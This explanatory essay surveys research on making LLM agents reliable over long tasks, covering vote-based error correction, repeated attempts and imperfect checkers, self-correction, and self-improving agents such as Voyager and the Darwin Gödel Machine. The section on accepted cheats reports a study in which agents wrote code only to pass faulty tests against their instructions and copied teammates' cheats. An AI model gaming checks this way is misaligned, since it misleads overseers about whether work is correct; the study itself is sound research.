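In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so twenty disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks (six take 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a version of the puzzle and found that their failures fit a build-up of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

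Repetition can correct errors when they are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a three-part harness called MAKER to do this.

The first part uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that uses another disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to the next call. No call includes the earlier conversation, so a past error can cause trouble only through a wrong position.

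The second part is voting. The harness sends the same prompt repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin. The first sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. Since this holds for every such pair, the chance that the right answer wins is

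pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. The table shows the results for a model that gets 99% of moves right.

| Required lead, k | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
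| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more calls and increases the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Each vote added to the lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so k has to grow only slowly as tasks get longer. At k = 5, a billion-step task would have a 90% chance of success.

Voting and splitting the task depend on each other. With one move per call but no voting, a million-move run would almost certainly contain an error. Voting on complete solutions would fail too, because almost no attempts would be correct and any two would be unlikely to match. By this calculation, nearly all of the improvement is interaction gain, as in the fifty-step chain, and none of it requires a better model.

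The third part of MAKER discards suspicious replies, meaning those in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the words and word fragments in which models read and write. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model tried to move disk 2, which was underneath disk 1, and then kept repeating the same arguments until it reached the length limit. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding bad replies mainly reduced the number of moves that got a wrong answer on both of the first two votes.

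Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves before choosing one for the full run. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, could provide the reliability they wanted for much less money. They estimate that choosing it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but they found its hosting service less dependable. With k set to 3, gpt-4.1-mini completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total.

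### What MAKER was given, and where voting fails

MAKER's designers supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle, decided what counted as a step and specified what one call should pass to the next. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to study execution separately from what they call insight. They also describe an early version that splits up problems by itself and votes on how to do so. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy with six digits. But multiplication, like the puzzle, breaks down into small steps with definite answers, so this result is little evidence of how the system would do at work such as designing a program or investigating an illness. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide in this way.

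A short program can also solve Towers of Hanoi, so an agent with a code interpreter could replace three million model calls with one tool call. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle to test whether model-based systems can stay reliable over very long chains, not to obtain its solution. The reply is reasonable for a test of error correction. But as a guide to building agents, the result applies mainly to long tasks whose steps need a model's judgement, and it is often hardest to tell whether two answers match in those tasks.

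Shared errors are a more serious problem. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. If a model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting the right move to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%. A single move like that would make almost every run fail. This may also be why taking the most common answer improved results on the running sum so little.

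A mild case occurred in MAKER at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The top disk on one peg was disk 2, but in some replies the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and proposed moving disk 13 onto it. The right move eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues say that other tasks may need stronger ways to make errors independent, such as rewording the prompt or using different models.

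Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of pieces must swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. The researchers again supplied the best strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. The puzzle takes only 143 moves with eleven pieces on each side, but with OpenAI's o4-mini the method broke down beyond that size. The steps in Towers of Hanoi were uniformly easy, with error rates of at most 8% for the same model on puzzles of up to twelve disks. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to what voting can achieve.

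The solution was to give the model slightly more context. When the votes on a move disagreed, the harness had the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and counted which move these sequences gave at the disputed step. Writing out later moves can expose a contradiction that a single move would hide. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with thirteen pieces on each side. GPT-5.2 also tended to keep going correctly once the first move in a sequence was right, a favourable counterpart to self-conditioning. The hard moves largely differed between models, so a vote among several models might avoid some of the errors that one model repeats across its votes.

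### Where errors enter real runs

In ordinary agent work, no one supplies a perfect plan, and a command can be wrong yet run without an error message. Tool errors, which don't include these mistakes, are uncommon. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, 0.3 to 1.6% of steps ended in a tool error, with Claude Opus 5 at 0.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 1.6%.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied wrong decisions in 2,518 agent runs, using human judgements of individual steps for most of them. In software engineering, 3% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40% after a wrong one. In tasks done in a computer terminal, the figures were 5% and 58%.

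Errors therefore come in clusters. If each step depended only on the one before it, then based on the software figures, about 5% of all steps would be wrong. About 42% of 28-step runs would be free of mistakes, compared with 25% if errors occurred independently at the same rate. Applying the chain formula to an average error rate can therefore make agents look less reliable than they are. Clustering also means that a run with one mistake is likely to contain several.

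These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks are harder than others, and a hard task would produce many errors even if one error didn't lead to another. The planted mistakes in the running sum are better evidence of cause and effect, but they come from a much simpler task. Both explanations probably apply in real runs, along with a third, that later steps often build on the result of an earlier mistake.

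When an agent fails at a long task, it has often made the decisive mistake early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The typical failed run had 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one case, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, but the command failed silently. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to record its work in the project's version history.

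These errors look early partly because, in 82% of failing runs, the agent kept working after the point of no return, often repairing the wrong problem. This made the run longer without changing when the error had occurred. Still, a harness that checks only the finished product will detect an early mistake too late if it stays hidden for many steps.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors to information that the agent had, or could easily have checked, but ignored or misread, and only 33% to missing knowledge or ability. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model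 labelled these runs, and no human checked its consistency, so these percentages are less certain than those from the two larger studies.

Wang and colleagues also judged whether returning the agents to their state just before the error would have helped. They thought this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again.

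Agents recover from many mistakes. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents corrected at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Rahman and colleagues found that recovery depended heavily on the kind of task. Only 30.5% of all runs with an identifiable first mistake went on to succeed. Software agents failed to notice their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents working through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test reveals an error that a software agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. The terminal tasks offered less of this feedback, so an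 agent could detect a mistake and still have no reliable way to tell whether it had fixed it.

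## Repeated attempts and the quality of the checker

An agent can use tests to find a mistake in the middle of a run. It can also attempt the whole task many times from the beginning and use tests to pick an attempt that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this could raise scores without changing the model.

One benchmark in the study was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The model has to edit a project's code so that it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 separate attempts per problem, it solved 56% at least once. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while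 one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

### How coverage grows

The formula for retrying a single step also works for a whole task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, coverage after k attempts (here the chance of at least one success) is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.05 and 50 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 8%, so coverage is 92%.

Benchmarks rarely follow this curve, because their tasks aren't equally hard. The DeepSeek model covered 56% of SWE-bench Lite problems in 250 attempts. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, it would have covered 99% in 25. For example, a model that succeeds 41% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest has an average success rate of 5%. Fifty attempts cover 46% of the tasks, compared with 92% if the model had a 5% chance on each one. It solves the easy tasks within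 the first few attempts, but needs about 240 to reach 92%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the chance that every attempt fails falls as attempts increase. On any one task, doubling the number of attempts squares that chance, so 10% becomes 1%. The average over many tasks falls much more slowly. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts only about halves it. In general, the average falls as a power of k when enough tasks have success rates close to zero, and the more such tasks there are, the slower it falls.

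A second model does not necessarily solve the problems that the first one misses, either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed attempts at 128 maths problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was right 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It solved only 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the problems. Another small model, Gemma-7B, struggled with largely the same ones. Splitting the attempts between the two models would have added 5 percentage points to the success rate if their failures had been unrelated, but it added only 1.6.

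### From coverage to correct answers

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user needs one answer. On SWE-bench Lite, the same tests defined success and picked out the successful attempts, so the 56% figure depends on a checker that is never wrong by the benchmark's own standard. The tests were themselves unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, where they could give different results for the same code.

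Repeated attempts and a checker each add little without the other. If an agent makes 50 attempts but can't tell which are correct, it has to submit one at random, and with p = 0.05 it is still right only 5% of the time. A perfect checker with only one attempt to inspect doesn't raise that rate either. An agent with both 50 attempts and a perfect checker succeeds 92% of the time, so the whole 87-point improvement is interaction gain. This is about the strongest arithmetic case for recombination, and it depends on the checker being perfect.

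A proof checker comes close to this ideal, because any formal proof it accepts is correct. Other methods are far less reliable. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per maths problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when majority voting or a model trained to score answers chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting worked on single moves in Towers of Hanoi, but it fails when the right answer is rare among the attempts.

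A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what further attempts can achieve. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 2,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 51% of accepted answers are right. If it accepts only 1% of the wrong answers, it accepts 19 of them, and 84% of accepted answers are right.

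Iyengar gives a formula for the chance that an agent submits a right answer after N attempts, if it chooses at random among the answers the checker accepts. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The formula is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more attempts don't change it. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as attempts accumulate.

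| Attempts at p = 0.05 | Perfect checker | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 80% | 51% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 84% | 51% |

With few attempts, the three checkers give similar results, so a small trial can make a mediocre checker look adequate.

### Measurements of imperfect checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They let models attempt short programming problems, used each problem's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

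Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o was right more often than their accepted programs. Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for submitting a wrong program. If the penalty is four times the value of a right answer, an accepted program has to be right more than 80% of the time to be worth submitting. With that penalty, all four models in this test did best with five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. Later attempts were riskier because the easy problems were already solved, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the remaining ones.

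Iyengar confirmed that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. On the same kind of problem, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the previous pattern because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. In 100 attempts, the weak model gets about one wrong program and ten right ones past the tests, and the strong model gets about three wrong and 90 right. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Developers who change the model therefore also need to measure the checker again.

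Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, and nine calls to the judges were no better than one. On graduate-level science questions, the judges agreed less on wrong answers, and nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. A checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. With only one attempt per task, a strict model-based checker lowered a coding agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

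More recent selectors recover much of the coverage that repeated attempts provide. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5.4 nano to make eight attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-vetted bug reports. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 79.0%. Their selector, which used model calls to criticise and compare the candidates without access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4%, a gain of 9.4 points with the model's weights unchanged. For another model, the selector recovered 24% of the possible gain, and 40% when it was given more of the project's code and the same candidates.

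As a model generates more candidates, the best one still tends to improve more than the one the checker picks. *Beyond the Verdict*, a 2026 paper on judging code, compares ways of choosing among programs written by Qwen3-30B for a set of competition problems. Going from 8 candidates to 64 raised the score with perfect selection from 81.1% to 86.3%, but the score with an earlier checking agent, whose results the paper reproduces, rose only from 73.6% to 73.7%.

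### Accepted cheats in teams of agents

When agents share their work, a false acceptance can change what other agents do as well as produce a bad answer. The arithmetic so far counts only the bad answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this wider effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem came with a faulty test, so the checker rejected correct code and accepted code written just to pass. The agents' instructions forbade writing such code, but they could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

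Agents using gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence alone led 44% of single agents to cheat. In a more controlled comparison, putting one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

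Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat suggests to agents that the system permits cheating, and it also shows them how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the accepted label mattered. But most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been overturned, so seeing the method must matter too. A better checker didn't fully stop the cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

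Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating carried over to new problems only in some settings. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

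Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that only a cheat could pass, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in ordinary work. They do show that attempts stop being independent once agents can read one another's results. Agents can use the shared record to reuse one another's solutions, including wrong answers that the checker accepted.

### Correcting a failed attempt

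An agent can also revise a failed attempt instead of starting over. How much this helps depends on whether something outside the model, such as a test, has checked the work.

Early results for self-correction without outside feedback were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise their own answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Much of the success reported in earlier papers came from using an answer key this way.

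An accurate model can gain little from reviewing all its answers. At 95% accuracy, it has 19 right answers for each wrong one. If the review makes 5% of the right answers wrong, it has to correct 95% of the wrong ones to break even.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models that check their work as they write. Studies of these models still find little correction once the model has reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on examples with more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate. Examples in which reflection fixed a mistake were no more useful than examples in which it only confirmed a right answer. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction", in which a model rewords a faulty step and continues with the same logic.

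There is some evidence that models can do better at self-correction. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that prompting for fuller reflection fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had failed. But that figure covers only earlier failures, so it doesn't count any right answers that the same prompting would have made wrong.

Outside feedback gives the model information it didn't have. A failing test can show the input that broke the program, the expected result and the actual one. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, compared ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding tasks. Separate attempts with a perfect checker levelled off at 86.7% of the tasks, while revising in response to test results reached 100%. The gap is only two tasks, and the tests that gave the feedback also scored the final programs.

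Feedback helps only if it reveals the fault. A tool that inspected the code's form without running it didn't help with bugs in the program's behaviour. A model that judged slides and figures from screenshots missed text that had run off the edge, because the screenshot cropped it out. It called 14 of 15 figures perfect, but direct measurement found only three without defects.

The model also has to be able to use the feedback. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a small coding model, Qwen3.5-4B, retry tasks it had failed on SWE-bench Verified. The harness restored the original code and showed the model its failed edit and the test output. Before further training, the model did worse with this feedback than with a fresh second attempt, perhaps because the failed edit misled it. After reinforcement learning that included such recoveries, it did better with the feedback.

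Their results cover the four conditions needed to calculate an interaction gain. The original model solved 27.9% of the problems on its first attempt and 36.3% within two, while the trained model solved 41.7% and 52.8%. A second attempt alone added 8.4 points, and training alone added 13.8. Together they added 24.9 points, so the interaction gain was only 2.7. With up to eleven attempts, the trained model reached 70.7%, but a model whose training included no practice at recovery reached 67.3%, so most of that later improvement came from having more attempts and a checker.

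### Larger budgets

Recent studies often measure effort in tokens because one long run can contain many internal retries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks required at least ten million tokens to solve. In AISI's further cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

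Some of these curves don't measure what a user would receive. On tasks with right and wrong answers, AISI's paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a run full credit if any of its submissions is correct. Like coverage, this score assumes that someone can recognise the correct submission.

Longer runs can also make results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made agents keep working until they had used up a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. The decline may partly reflect the test's design, since forcing an agent to continue after it has found the answer gives it more chances to spoil it. Agents can also stop making progress because they lack a better idea. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other models by training them. On hard competition maths,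 using about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, because the agents kept refining their initial strategy.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that performance levels off as token use grows in every period of model releases, but that newer models can benefit from more tokens before it does. A harness that allows long runs may therefore add little to one model and a great deal to its successor. Comparing only the older model in a short run with the newer one in a long run would not show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the longer run.

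Even the newest models fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own code through a series of steps. Each model made four attempts at every task. The third column below shows what the coverage formula would give if all the tasks were equally hard.

| Model | Solved per attempt | Expected within four attempts | Solved within four attempts |
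|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 54% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 35% | 27.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 solved much the same tasks on each attempt, so repetition added less than seven points. The tasks Gemini 4 Argon solved varied more between attempts. It succeeds only a little more than half as often as Claude Fable 5.1 on a single attempt, but would beat it with four attempts and a perfect checker.

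## Agents that build and reuse their own tools

An agent that finds a working solution after several attempts can save it and use it again. If it can also build new solutions out of saved ones, its abilities might grow quickly while the model stays the same. Researchers have tried this in a computer game, software engineering, routine data collection and visual puzzles. Some agents solved tasks they had previously failed. Others solved much the same tasks at lower cost, which is useful but a different kind of progress.

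### Skills in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent of the same name that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. GPT-4 reads a text description of the character's surroundings and possessions instead of seeing the screen, then writes a short program to control the character. These programs use basic tools that people had already supplied, such as commands for mining a block or crafting an item.

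Voyager has three main parts. The first sets goals by having GPT-4 propose the next task based on what the character owns, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. GPT-4 is instructed to propose varied tasks that aren't too hard yet. The second is the skill library, which stores programs that worked. The third is self-checking, in which a separate call to GPT-4 judges whether a program achieved its goal and, if not, suggests a correction. GPT-4 also receives error messages and reports from the game. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another goal.

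The paper's examples show how Voyager learns a skill. Suppose it tries to craft a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 writes a program and the game runs it, but the checker finds six planks, four sticks and a crafting table in the character's inventory and no pickaxe, so it rejects the attempt and suggests using three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 revises the program, and once the checker finds a pickaxe, the harness saves the program as craftWoodenPickaxe. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the program, which the harness converts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

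Later, Voyager decides to mine cobblestone. The harness converts a rough plan for this task into numbers in the same way and retrieves the five skills with the closest descriptions. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among the five 96.5% of the time. GPT-4 then writes a larger program, mineCobblestone, which looks for a pickaxe and, if there isn't one, calls craftWoodenPickaxe, reusing every step of that program with a single line. Then it searches for stone and mines eight blocks. After passing its own check, mineCobblestone joins the library, where later programs can call it.

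### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general-purpose agent designs they had adapted to Minecraft. Each agent had 160 rounds of writing code. Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the others. The table shows the number of rounds each agent needed, averaged over three runs, to make its first tool of each kind.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
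|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The skill library explains almost none of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT on the early tools. It seems to have mattered more later, because without it the number of new items levelled off. But the only evidence that it made diamond tools possible is one success in three runs.

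The other two parts mattered more. Removing self-checking reduced the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%, and choosing goals at random reduced it by 93%. If the full system scores 100, the version without self-checking scores 27 and the version with random goals scores 7. A version with neither self-checking nor sensible goals can't score below zero, so the interaction gain is at least 100 − 27 − 7, or 66. About two-thirds of Voyager's discoveries therefore depended on having sensible goals and a checker together. Random goals are a harsh comparison, since many were impossible at the time, but this is still one of the clearest measured cases of parts that work much better in combination.

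The choice of model also mattered. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 set the goals and checked the results in both versions.

Wang and colleagues then moved the agents to a new world, emptied their inventories and gave them four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with a limit of 50 rounds per run. Voyager succeeded in all twelve runs with its library and in eleven without it. The library mainly reduced the number of rounds per success, from about 30 to 19. AutoGPT failed all twelve runs on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. So the library made Voyager more efficient at tasks it could already do, and increased AutoGPT's capability by helping it complete tasks it couldn't otherwise finish within the limit.

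### An agent that rewrites its own harness

Voyager added to its library without changing its harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent change its harness too. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes changes and tests them.

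The search starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an existing agent, and OpenAI's o1 reads the record of a task that agent failed and proposes a general improvement. The agent edits its own code to add the improvement, producing a new agent. The new agent attempts at least ten programming tasks, and up to 200 if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all working agents so far. About half of the new agents passed this test.

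The archive keeps weak agents because their descendants may turn out to be strong. Better agents are more likely to be selected, but an agent's chance falls as it produces more working offspring. By the paper's formula, an agent that solves 20% of tasks and has no offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that solves 50% and has nine. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

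Some changes improved the agent's tools, letting it view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Others changed its workflow, so that it made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose the best one. It also checked whether an edit had changed the program itself or only its tests, and tried again if necessary. Part of the gain therefore came from retries and selection, which make each task more expensive.

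With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed model, changes to the harness alone raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. But the starting harness was deliberately basic. OpenHands, a harness built by people, scored 51% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. The search therefore matched what programmers had already achieved with the model. It cost about $22,000 and took two weeks of computing.

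The second benchmark, Polyglot, has tasks in several programming languages. The best agent found in the search solved 38% of the 50 tasks used there but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14% on both. Some of the best agent's apparent advantage was probably luck, since it was chosen from many agents for its score on those 50 tasks.

### Does self-improvement compound?

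Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its successors. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points, and letting the improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain. A version that kept only the latest agent, with no archive of earlier ones, reached 23%, because one bad change could hold back everything after it.

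The 11-point difference is the best evidence here for a compounding effect, but the experiment is expensive and hard to repeat, and the full version cost more than twice as much to run as either reduced version. On the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, three runs of the full version averaged 40.7% on the 50 search tasks, compared with 28% for the version with a fixed modifier. That makes chance a less likely explanation, although a gain over 80 rounds doesn't show that the process would continue to accelerate.

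Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the harness that the search had found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Starting harness | Discovered harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model scored one point lower than the older one in the starting harness but 9.5 points higher in the discovered harness, an interaction gain of 10.5 points. With only 200 tasks, chance could account for much of this. Still, testing both models only in the starting harness would have shown no progress between them.

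Harnesses didn't always transfer so well. The one found by searching on Polyglot, with o3-mini attempting the tasks, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Differences this small could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements carry over. Transfer between benchmarks worked better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The harness developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's Polyglot score to 28.9%, while the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

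Later systems have changed how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't alter the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

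### Saved skills and cheaper runs

The Darwin Gödel Machine spends weeks improving an agent before anyone uses it. *SkillCraft* instead tests whether agents create useful skills during ordinary work. Each task asks for the same kinds of information about several items, such as dog breeds, cocktails or software projects. The easiest tasks cover three items with three tool calls each, and the hardest cover five items with five calls each.

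Agents attempted every task both with and without the ability to save skills. Four extra tools gave them this ability, letting them save a skill as code, list the saved skills, inspect one and run one. The harness rejected code with syntax errors, reported any failures when a skill ran, and flagged skills whose output was mostly blank.

In one task, the agent had to compile a menu of five cocktails from five sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one skill that looked up a given cocktail in all five sources, then ran it for each cocktail. It finished the task using about 213,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried three times to write a similar skill, but its code kept failing. It went back to calling the tools one by one, used 1.14 million tokens and failed the task.

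A skill saves tokens because the model no longer has to read the full output of each tool and write the next call. The skill's code passes the output directly to the next tool and returns only the parts that the task needs. The table shows the results for all eight models on the full benchmark. The token figures include only tasks that the model solved both with and without skills.

| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in tokens | Skill runs without errors |
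|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 96% | −71% | 81% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 93% | 94% | −11% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 90% | −79% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 92% | −54% | 93% |
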